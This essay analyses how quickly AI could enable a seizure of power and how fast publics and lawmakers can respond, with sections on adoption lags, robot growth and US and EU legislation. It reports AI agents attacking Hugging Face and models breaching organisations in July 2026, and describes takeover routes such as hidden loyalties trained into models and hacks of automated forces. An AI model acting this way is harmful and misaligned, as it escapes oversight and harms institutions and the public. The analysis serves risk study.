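Early adoption figures fit this account. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024.

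These numbers come from weaker systems than today's. They are good evidence that access alone does not change how people work, but a poor basis for predicting how quickly people would hand over work to a system that clearly did it better.

The newsletter also contains one sign that adoption can be fast. GPT-5 automatically selects when to think, and its release dramatically increased the use of thinking models. By changing a default, the supplier quickly caused a shift that users had not made on their own in almost a year. Similarly, once a ministry or newsroom relies on an AI product, the supplier can change what the product does without another round of adoption. Institutions that adopt AI now therefore shorten the lag that would remain if a takeoff began.

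### How well the brakes hold

Most of these brakes act on people who are held accountable for their mistakes. Hospitals and car makers test slowly because victims sue and regulators can withdraw a licence, as they did with the robotaxi company Cruise. A group that intends to put itself above the law has less to fear from lawsuits and regulators, although an unreliable system could still ruin its plans. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their case for slow diffusion does not cover armed force, which is central to a coup.

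Scott Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge so capable that estimates of what it cannot do will be worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so improving its design cannot remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

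The reply works better against organisational obstacles than against legal ones. Electric motors could not reorganise a factory around themselves, but a sufficiently able AI could study how an office works, write down what its staff know and take over whole jobs as a new employee would. It still could not shorten a notice period set by statute. Cunningham and colleagues make a related distinction about research, where slow diffusion or regulation may keep humans in their jobs even when AI can match them at the same cost. They add that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially even if AI progress became self-sustaining.

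*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) brought the two camps together, but their expectations still differ widely. One expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, and the other expects gradual growth from year to year.

### How fast robots could multiply

Physical equipment looks like the firmest obstacle, and Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates how quickly AI could overcome it in three stages. In the first, AI systems direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and, together with automated factories, build a complete copy of themselves about once a year using today's physical technology. In the third, very small machines assemble materials and products.

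Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to reach a similar estimate, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, discuss the case for doubling times of only a week and the limits that natural resources would set.

No modern economy has come close to doubling every year, but even that pace is slow compared with a short takeoff. The table shows how much a stock of robots would grow if it doubled every year from the first day. This assumption overstates early growth, because factories could reach that rate only after they no longer needed people.

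| Takeoff length | Growth in the stock of robots |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.26 times |
| 1 year | 2 times |
| 3 years | 8 times |
| 10 years | about 1,000 times |

In a takeoff of a year or less, a group would have to fight with little more than the robots that existed at the start. Over ten years, a small number of robots could grow into a mass army, but the factories, mines and power lines needed to build and power them would be hard to hide. In the first stage, the work would also depend on human workers, who could refuse to do it. An industrial explosion therefore helps an armed takeover mainly when takeoff is long, which also gives opponents the most time to respond.

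A government that already faces little opposition might gain more from AI. Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build the best AI and still achieve industrial dominance. Such a state could build factories and power stations despite local objections, avoiding one of the delays that slow democracies.

### Which routes need the most physical change

Some routes to control require far more change in the physical world than others. The lags in this table are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them. Each lag starts when the capability first exists.

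| Route | New equipment needed | Slowest part | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing soldiers | Robots, weapons, factories, power | Building them | 3 years or more |
| Replacing civil servants | Computers | Procurement, law, staff resistance | 1 to 5 years |
| Controlling information | None, if people already use the channel | Displacing rival channels | Months to years |
| Persuading key people | None | Gaining access and trust | Weeks to months |
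| Cyber operations | None | Finding a way in | Days to months |

The lag for soldiers could be shorter than it looks, because a group need not replace a whole army. 80,000 Hours points out that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. The group might not have to build anything either. If the state has already spent the years and money to automate part of its forces, the group could turn that part against the government through a hidden loyalty, control over the chain of command or a hack. The lag protects a country against this route only until its own forces automate, so the terms on which an army buys AI matter more than how fast the AI then improves.

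Replacing civil servants takes far less equipment but faces almost every other kind of delay. The new systems need access to tax, health and police records. Some laws require a named official to make a decision, and staff who expect to lose their jobs have a strong incentive to point out errors. The route could still attract a would-be ruler, because AI systems would replace the people who might refuse an order. In a state that follows its own rules, the replacement would probably take years and happen in public view.

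Control of information does not require deep adoption, because somebody who asks a chatbot about an election needs it for only a few minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that AI accounted for so few working hours, which is true for the economy but not for control of information. In the fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the president wants to block a merger between two AI companies. A council that runs on one company's systems produces economic models that predict collapse, citizens' own AI advisers defend the merger, and the proposal to block it is quietly dropped. This happens about three years after the breakthrough, and it works because nearly everyone depends on the same two suppliers. People with several independent sources could compare the answers, so controlling information becomes a fast route to political control only after the market has narrowed.

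For persuasion, the dispute is over whether the capability can exist at all. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They note that one well-known set of tests asked people only to state a belief or give a £20 bonus to charity, which are much smaller requests than asking an official to break the law.

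Alexander objects that evolution never selected humans for the greatest possible skill at persuasion and forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. The 2026 reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the predictions about both tasks among those already failing. Even if the original prediction held, it would leave out much of politics, because a minister who believes a contract serves the country does not feel she is acting against her interests when she signs it.

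Cyber operations have the shortest lag. According to Binder, the US government placed temporary export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the model's hacking abilities. The government did not have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt the model to conclude that the capability mattered. Chan and colleagues think cyber attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI, which would limit the attackers' advantage if defenders had equally good systems. Outsiders would not have such systems during the half-year or so before open models caught up.

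The fast routes achieve less by themselves. A hacker can steal money and secrets or shut down a power grid, but governing still requires someone to collect taxes and give orders that people or machines will obey. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that, in power grabs generally, a group that seizes a single institution may still be a long way from making all the important decisions. The fast routes are most dangerous where a slow one is already complete, for example when hackers reach an army that relies on AI, or a persuaded minister hands over a ministry that has dismissed its staff. Where neither soldiers nor officials have been replaced, the lag still limits a group's ability to hold power, even if it could begin its attempt within days.

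### What can shorten the lag

A crisis shortens the steps that consist of waiting for permission. A government that fears attack can skip competitive bidding, accept shorter tests and grant temporary clearances. Steps fixed by rule or by physics shrink less. A rule requiring 15 days' notice of meetings may have held up American authorisation of the first Covid-19 vaccine, and a factory still takes months to build. A crisis would therefore shorten the lag most for replacing civil servants and for arming soldiers with systems that manufacturers already produce. It would do much less to speed up the building of a robot army, since none exists yet.

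An AI developer can use its own systems without waiting for anyone else to adopt them. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is digital, that success is often easy to measure, and that the company already has the data and unwritten knowledge about its own work. Hardly any of the factors that Narayanan and Kapoor say slow adoption apply to this internal use. AI came to do most of Anthropic's coding within a year and a half, whereas factories took decades to reorganise around electricity. Outsiders might not see such use for some time, because current rules require little disclosure of it.

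A developer could use AI internally to plan, hack, design weapons on paper and train hidden loyalties into the models it will later sell. It may be able to put a new capability to these uses within days. But a company has no army, police force or tax office, so to govern with its AI it must get its systems into institutions that other people run, or break into those institutions.

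## How quickly publics notice and mobilize

A developer that puts its systems into ministries and armies, or breaks into them, does something outsiders can see. The public then reacts in four stages. People notice that something has happened, work out who is responsible, organise, and gain the leverage to make those responsible stop.

Each stage of a public's reaction has its own delays. The public is slower to notice harm when it is kept secret or spread thinly across many people. Working out who is responsible takes technical evidence, which the responsible party often holds. People with no existing group or audience are slow to organise. The public often has to wait for leverage until the other side needs something from it, such as a vote, a permit or a day's work.

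### Two cases from before advanced AI

In October 2011 Lamar Smith, a Republican congressman, introduced the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA). It would have let the government and copyright holders seek court orders barring American payment companies and advertisers from doing business with foreign websites accused of piracy. On 18 January 2012 the English Wikipedia blacked out its pages for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo with a black box. By Google's count, about seven million people signed its petition. ProPublica, a news organisation that tracked members' positions, counted 31 opponents in Congress before the blackout and 101 the day after. On 20 January the Senate majority leader postponed a vote on a companion bill, and Smith postponed SOPA.

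The two days from protest to retreat make the public look faster than it was, because the earlier stages were already over. The bill had been public for twelve weeks, its sponsors were known, and campaigners had held a first day of protest in November. The organisers also ran websites that already had millions of visitors, and they only needed Congress to do nothing, which is easier than getting it to act.

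Opponents of the National Security Agency (NSA) had none of these advantages. The agency began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk after the attacks of September 2001, and from May 2006 it did so under secret court orders. *USA Today* reported that month that the agency was building a database of calls, but the legal basis stayed secret. Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two senators who knew the classified details, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry to learn how the government interpreted the law, but secrecy rules prevented them from explaining why. Proof came on 5 June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had copied.

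Even then, 56% of respondents in a poll by the Pew Research Center and the *Washington Post* over the next few days called the phone programme an acceptable way to investigate terrorism. An attempt in the House to cut off its funding failed by 12 votes that July. The USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection, became law on 2 June 2015. The NSA stopped at the end of November, about 30 months after the exposure and nine and a half years after the first of the secret court orders.

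The law passed when it did partly because the section of the Patriot Act that the NSA relied on had expired the day before. The government now needed a vote in Congress, and critics could withhold theirs, as SOPA's opponents had done. An expiry date in a law can therefore give the public leverage that would otherwise take years to build.

Under the invented figures used earlier, a reaction as fast as the one against SOPA fits within the response window of even a four-month takeoff. The 30 months that followed Snowden's disclosures fit within the window of a three-year takeoff but not a one-year takeoff.

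### The intrusions of July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents ran from 11 to 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. More than a month later, on 26 August, METR's independent investigators reported that about 700 of the 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

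Other intrusions took longer to become public. On 30 July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests that dated back to April. In these cases, someone could at least examine the victims' computers. A group that used AI to plan a seizure of power, or to train hidden loyalties into a model, might leave no such evidence outside its own offices.

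The timing was lucky for the public, because the midterm elections for Congress fell on 3 November, 110 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. If the attack had come a year later, voters would have waited nearly 16 months for the next national election.

But nobody has shown that the intrusions moved many votes. Voters were mostly faced with data centres, and the campaign against those was well under way by July. Fortune (2025) reported in November 2025 that critics of data centres had the advantage in elections, though no exit poll had yet tested whether people voted on the issue. *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (Canary Media, 2026) describes how voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every incumbent on their city council in April 2026, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data centre. By 21 July, Parks (2026) had reported in *Data center popularity low across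 the political spectrum* that opposition to nearby data centres had risen among supporters of all parties since January.

### Counting the ballot measures

On 7 April, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* listed at least five local votes in four states. By early November, the year's total had reached at least 50. That is quick growth for a movement made up of separate local campaigns.

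Public mobilization was still slow compared with a four-month takeoff, and some campaigns failed for procedural reasons. On 26 March, campaigners in Ohio got permission to collect signatures for a statewide ban on data centres that draw more than 25 megawatts. They needed 413,487 valid signatures by 1 July, and the proposal did not qualify. A court in Independence, Missouri, ruled that residents could not force a vote on a tax incentive. In Mason, Michigan, no vote took place because the council repealed the ordinance that residents had petitioned against. The mayor pointed out that the council could re-enact it at its next meeting.

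Reports of the November results conflict because they count different things. The figure of 33 comes from a tracker called Data Centers on the Ballot. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* explains that it covers measures that had passed or were leading late on election night, with about a dozen still uncounted. The figure "33 of 45" probably has the same origin. Ballotpedia lists 41 measures in 10 states for that day. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, written after officials had counted all 41 but before Ohio certified its results, found that voters favoured limits in 40.

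Voters chose limits in 40 of the 41 places. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra review of industrial projects. At most 39 measures passed, because one of the 40 results for limits was a refusal to open public land to data centres. Totals above 41 cover all of 2026, for which *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's count as 46 results for limits out of 47 decided.

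### What the exit poll measured

The NBC News exit poll is the main evidence that AI mattered nationally. In the poll, 23% of voters called the subject a crucial factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major one, for the much-quoted total of 56%. Published accounts paraphrase the question differently. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) gives its subject as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* gives it as data centres alone. If the broader wording is right, the result doesn't distinguish voters worried about a water supply from voters worried about a coup.

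Voters could also call several issues crucial or major. AI and data centres ranked last of the five issues they rated, far behind government corruption at 90% and the cost of living at 89%. Far fewer people pick AI when asked to choose between issues. In Puck's *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), a poll taken before the intrusions, 1% named AI as their most important issue and another 3% put it second. The two results are compatible, since an issue can influence many people's votes without being the deciding factor for most of them. Because the questions differ, the polls can't show whether concern rose after July.

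CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. This may not be independent confirmation, because the polling firm SSRS ran a single exit poll for CBS News, NBC and four other news organisations in 2025 and polled voters for several outlets again in 2026.

### Electricity bills or freedoms

Campaigners treated data centres as a cost-of-living issue. Lori Lodes, president of the advocacy group Climate Power, said the subject had "really defined affordability for folks". The public's explanations were more varied. In August 2026 survey researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 American adults about data centres and had them explain their views in their own words. Their Talking Points Memo article, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, reports that 65% opposed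 construction in their community. Of the answers, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% quality of life, 13% distrust of AI and its industry, and 10% utility costs.

Electricity bills explain less of the opposition to data centres than the campaign slogans suggest, although some people who mentioned the environment or quality of life probably also had power supplies in mind. Fear for political freedom is not among the main reasons. The closest is general distrust of AI, and the example the researchers quote for it is a wish for better regulation and proof of safety. CBS found that most voters think AI does more harm than good, and that those voters oppose having a data centre nearby. This links distrust of AI to opposition to data centres, but it doesn't show which harms people had in mind.

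Alex Roark, a former Federal Communications Commission official, reads the vote differently. He told Broadband Breakfast that it was really about a small number of people gaining so much power over everyone else's lives. He said many data centres had arrived under non-disclosure agreements and without consulting residents. When CBS News (2026) had voters choose their most important issue, the state of democracy came second to the economy. But those who chose democracy were particularly likely to call government corruption crucial, and the published results do not link concern about democracy to AI. Roark may be right, but the surveys do not yet support his reading.

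People's motives for opposing data centres determine what would satisfy them. Steve Haro, who runs a lobbying firm, suggested paying residents near a data centre about $300 a year towards their utility bills. If voters mainly object to costs, such a payment could end the opposition without reducing the owner's power.

The 40 wins also overstate this leverage. Many of the measures apply only above a threshold, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited period, 180 days in one case. State law often protects projects that already have approval. National Law Review's lawyers add that existing sites are becoming more valuable because new limits make competing capacity harder to build. A company that already owns enough computing power could therefore end up further ahead of its rivals.

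Politicians reacted before election day. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said in 2025 that his state would be the centre of AI development, but in 2026 he announced a halt to new data-centre permits. After the advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some, the state shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress and that House members from both parties formed a caucus meant to respond quickly to AI incidents.

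### How large a protest has to be

If elections are too far away, people can still protest. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all with very large aims such as removing a government or ending an occupation. The nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later noticed that no campaign had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, which in the United States would be about 12 million people.

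After the figure became famous as a rule, Chenoweth published several cautions about it in 2020. Two campaigns had passed the threshold and failed, one in Brunei in 1962 and one in Bahrain from 2011, and many successful campaigns never reached it. The figure describes peak participation in past attempts to change a regime, so it is a poor guide to campaigns for a new law. Successful movements had usually organised for a long time before the crowds appeared, so a large crowd may be more a sign of a strong movement than the cause of its success.

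Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. By Chenoweth's count, about 65% succeeded in the 1990s, but fewer than 34% have since 2010. Chenoweth suggests this is partly because online organising lets movements gather a crowd before they have built the strength to keep going, negotiate or call a strike. If so, movements that organise faster do not necessarily gain influence sooner.

Nonviolent campaigns in the original data lasted about three years on average. Some protests work much faster, as when South Koreans gathered outside their parliament within hours of the declaration of martial law in December 2024. They knew at once what had happened and who had done it, because the president had announced it on television. If decisions were gradually transferred to somebody's AI systems, there would be no single moment when the public learned this.

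80,000 Hours argues that strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI did all the economic and military work. In a takeoff of a few months, most workers and soldiers would still be in their jobs and could refuse to cooperate, but they would have very little time to organise. A ten-year takeoff would give them that time, but automation might meanwhile remove their power to refuse.

### Epistemic interference

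In an 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar uses "epistemic interference" to mean the erosion of people's ability to understand what is happening and to coordinate in their own interests. Some of it would be deliberate and some unplanned. Hadshar lists four sources: secrecy, the speed of AI progress, biased AI advisers, and persuasion campaigns. Hadshar calls this the least studied route to concentrated power and says it would probably not be enough without seizures of power or extreme wealth.

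The four sources would act at different stages. Secrecy delays noticing, and some of it is hard to avoid because developers may be unable to describe what their systems can do without giving away sensitive information. Biased advisers would make it harder to work out who is responsible. Persuasion could weaken the public's leverage at the last step. Hadshar imagines AI-run lobbying that targets each member of Congress individually, offering money and help with re-election. She adds that nobody knows how well such methods would work, since people may already be good at resisting them.

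The 2026 votes are only limited evidence that publics can resist persuasion. In Oregon, a city in Ohio, opponents of data-centre limits spent more than $300,000 and still lost, but the money paid for ordinary campaigning, aimed at people who could see the building sites for themselves.

A public that depends on AI advisers could be slower to notice events even if the advisers never said anything false. An adviser might leave out an event or rank it as unimportant, and its users would not know to ask about it. Today a story that one newspaper misses may still reach the public through another newspaper, a colleague or a neighbour, because these sources make different mistakes. If millions of people used the same model, they would tend to miss the same things.

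For illustration, suppose ten people each have a 20% chance of spotting a warning sign in any month. If they look independently, the chance that at least one of them spots it in a given month is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the average wait is a little over one month. If all ten see only what the same adviser shows them, the chance is 20% and the average wait is five months. The extra delay of nearly four months is about as long as the shortest of the four takeoffs.

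Using advisers from several companies would restore some of that independence, provided the companies did not share an interest in keeping quiet. Hadshar also recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers. Snowden could expose the NSA's programme because the agency needed thousands of staff and contractors to run its systems, and one of them objected. A developer that has automated most of its work employs far fewer people who could do the same.

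## How long elections and ordinary lawmaking take

A public that has noticed a danger and organised against it usually wants a law. In the United States, that means electing a Congress willing to pass one, getting a bill through committee and both chambers, and winning the president's signature. Officials then write detailed rules and companies get time to comply before anyone can punish a violation. Persuading members already in office avoids the wait for an election, which saves more than a year on average.

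### Waiting for an election

US House elections take place every two years, so voters who see a warning sign at a random point in the cycle wait an average of 12 months for the next election. The winners take their seats two months later, on 3 January. The average wait for a presidential election is two years.

Outgoing members keep legislating during the two months before the winners arrive, in what Americans call a lame-duck session. The Congress of 2019–20 passed 344 laws, 151 of them in its last two months, according to Pew Research Center's *Nothing lame about this lame duck*. One was a $900 billion economic relief bill that the parties had fought over for months before the election.

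Bills that have not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. New Congresses also tend to start slowly, especially when they face a president of the other party. In 1995, when Republicans had just won both chambers and were at odds with President Clinton, only 22 measures had become law by mid-August. That was the lowest total at that stage among the 18 Congresses Pew Research Center compared. The Democrats who take over both chambers in January 2027 will be in much the same position with President Trump.

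### From bill to law

Congress enacted roughly 3% of the bills introduced between 2009 and 2019, according to *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024). Averages based only on enacted bills therefore make lawmaking look faster and more certain than it is.

In *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower*, Hughes and Carlson (2015) report on a study of more than 2,200 important bills from 1949 to 2010. In their paper, *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process*, they count the days from a bill's introduction to its final passage, or to the end of the two-year Congress if it failed. Important bills took about 60 days longer when one party held the presidency and the other controlled at least one chamber. The delay appeared only when the parties were moderately or highly polarised, as they are now.

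Hughes and Carlson cite the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, as an example of slow lawmaking. It took 187 days from introduction in September 2009 to signature in March 2010, although Democrats held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. Debate had started long before September 2009.

Once both chambers agree on a text, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* explains that Congress can override a veto only by a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which it rarely does. Trump vetoed ten bills from the Congress of 2019–20, and Congress overrode him on one, the annual defence authorisation.

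### From signature to enforcement

Many laws leave the details to a government agency. The political scientists Simon Haeder and Susan Webb Yackee matched almost 350 laws with the draft rules that the Department of the Interior later wrote under them. They report in The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) that the median wait for a draft was just over a year when Congress required a rule and many years when Congress only allowed one.

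Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) describes a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen, which found that agencies took about 2.5 years to issue an economically significant rule after first listing it on their agenda. The Environmental Protection Agency took almost four. *Aviation Rulemaking*, a 2001 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Federal Aviation Administration waited at least five years to start work on a quarter of the rules Congress had ordered.

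Between 1995 and 2014, agencies missed more than half of the rulemaking deadlines set by Congress, according to a study described in R Street Institute's *Agencies miss rulemaking deadlines half the time*. They met nearly 80% of the deadlines that courts imposed. GAO notes that major rules then take effect only after another 60 days, so that Congress can review them.

All these figures come from before AI could help with drafting. Software might shorten the drafting considerably, but it would not shorten the 60 days. Legislators can avoid much of the delay by writing the duties into the law itself, as New York largely did with AI, though they then need to know in advance what to require.

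### How long the first AI laws took

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The EU's governments gave final approval in May 2024, 37 months after the proposal. Parliament and the governments had settled the text at first reading. European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that, between 2019 and 2024, EU laws settled at that stage took 17 months on average and those that needed a second reading took 39.

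The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Bans on a few uses applied from February 2025, and duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission got the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026, more than five years after it proposed the Act.

Duties for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring and policing, were also due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Legislators took eight months to postpone the duties, less than a quarter of the time they took to adopt them. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so even in full force it would do little about an armed seizure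 of power.

New York was faster, taking nine months to enact the RAISE Act, which sets safety and incident-reporting duties for frontier developers. Legislators introduced the bill in March 2025 and passed it in June, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, audits under SB 315 do not start until 2028, at least 17 months after the July 2026 intrusions.

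A veto delayed frontier AI safety legislation in California by a year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, then signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, in September 2025.

| Law | First proposed | Adopted | Date that matters most | Months from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2026, enforcement powers | 63 |
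| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | May 2024 | December 2027 to August 2028, duties start | 79 to 87 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027, in force | 22 |
| California SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026, in force | 23 |

These timelines start when someone proposed a law, which was after people first asked for one. The American states took about two years even for fairly modest duties.

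### Congress after the July intrusions

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on the FRONTIER Act a week after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack. The bill, sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and submit to independent audits. Its sponsors could move quickly because they had taken it from a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, dates the FRONTIER Act's introduction to June, before the attack.

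By mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed slowing AI development, and several more bills were in circulation. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted developers to include a way to shut their systems down. Josh Hawley, also a Republican, had a bipartisan safety bill, and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Senators in both parties expected none of the three to pass soon. Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

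The intrusions and the companies' own warnings had apparently not led Congress to agree on AI legislation. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had agreed on a plan and that some members doubted Congress needed to act at all. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said companies could regulate themselves. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Kennedy told Everett and Gold (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026) that an AI bill certainly could not pass before the midterms and probably could not pass in the lame-duck session either.

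The election changed who will control Congress, but by 4 December members still had no clear consensus on the core of an AI bill, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over part of their work.

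Congress had enacted none of these safety bills in the twenty weeks since Hugging Face's disclosure, a period longer than the shortest reference takeoff. The AI-related law most likely to pass before January was probably a limit on chip exports. Lawmakers hoped to attach it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, and leaders of both parties in the House supported the idea. The limit would affect China's access to computing power more than it would affect what frontier developers do in the United States.

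Over the same months, Congress passed a different bill quickly. Senators unveiled the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) in September. It speeds up federal approvals for projects including data centres, and includes provisions to protect other electricity customers from the cost of supplying those centres. KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it in November and the House followed on 1 December by 249 votes to 176. Trump had signalled that he would sign it.

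BAAJA had a cooperative president and strong industry support, and senators had negotiated it at length before unveiling it. In *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote*, Neenan (2026) reports a leading House Democrat's complaint that members had to vote without the usual hearings. The AI safety bills had no agreed text and faced a president who opposed regulation. The contrast suggests that disagreement slowed Congress on AI in 2026 more than procedure did.

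### What the new majority can do

If Democrats introduce an AI safety bill on the first day of the new Congress and it takes as long as the Affordable Care Act did, plus the 60 days that divided government adds on average, it would reach the president in early September 2027. That is nearly 14 months after Hugging Face's disclosure.

In the Senate, opponents can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to go ahead, and Democrats will have 56. Overriding a veto would be harder, since it takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats, so they would need up to 31 Republicans there and 11 in the Senate. If the override failed, the bill could not become law until the president changed his mind or left office in January 2029, 30 months after the disclosure and more than two years after the 2026 election.

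A majority does not need the president's signature to investigate. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and testimony, and many have promised to do so. Investigations could reveal what companies do with their internal models and so shorten the time to notice, but they cannot make a company stop.

### What fits into each takeoff

The table below compares elections and laws with the four reference durations. For laws, it counts how many could be completed one after another if work on the first began the day takeoff did. The six months for a federal law come from the Affordable Care Act. Agency rules add 30 months and the waiting period adds 2, for a total of 38. Waiting for an election and for the new members to take office adds another 14 months on average.

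| | 4 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House elections | 1 in 6 chance of one | even chance of one | 1 or 2 | 5 |
| Presidential elections | 1 in 12 chance of one | 1 in 4 chance of one | 3 in 4 chance of one | 2 or 3 |
| Complete two-year Congresses | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 4 |
| Federal laws that need no rules (6 months) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 19 |
| State laws at New York's pace (22 months) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
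| Federal laws with agency rules (38 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Federal laws with rules, after an election (52 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| EU laws at the AI Act's pace (63 months) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 38-month path is two months too long for a three-year takeoff. In the invented example at the start, the conversion lag exceeded the hidden time by two months, and adding those months to the three years would leave just enough time for one law. Agencies might also write an AI rule faster than average, or much more slowly if companies fought it.

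The six-month row is the most optimistic and the least typical. It applies only if a majority already agrees, the president will sign, and the law can bind companies without further rules. A one-year takeoff leaves time to pass such a law, but not if the first attempt fails.

### Acting before a law passes

People respond to laws they expect as well as to laws in force. Before its chief executive testified to two congressional committees in early December, the chip-maker Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify where its chips were. In September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external safety auditors. These six companies may have been trying to head off stricter rules, although several of their leaders had also described the dangers themselves.

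The threat of a future law works best on companies that expect to still be in business when it takes effect. Nvidia, for example, will still want export licences in 2028. The threat is weak against a group that expects to control the government by then, although its employees, investors and suppliers may be more cautious. Advance notice can even lead developers to work faster, because they know how long they have before audits begin.

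Laws already in force are a stronger answer to the delays in the table, because legislators have already made the decision. New York's incident-reporting duties will be an example from January 2027. But legislators wrote those duties in 2025 with the systems they knew in mind, and they cannot have foreseen every use of later ones.

States may also pass laws while Congress is still debating. Quorum, a company that sells legislative data, calculates in *State Legislatures Versus Congress* that states enact about 26% of their bills and Congress about 5.5%. The figure for Congress is higher than the 3% above, probably because the two counts use different methods, but the gap between states and Congress is large either way. Plural, another such company, reports in *Bill Passage Timelines in California* that the average California bill takes 32 to 33 weeks from introduction to final vote. In November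 2026 Democrats took full control of six more state governments, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance.

State legislatures have gaps in their calendars too. Texas holds regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, from January to about the end of May. If a warning sign appeared in June 2027, its legislators would have to wait until January 2029 to respond unless the governor called a special session.

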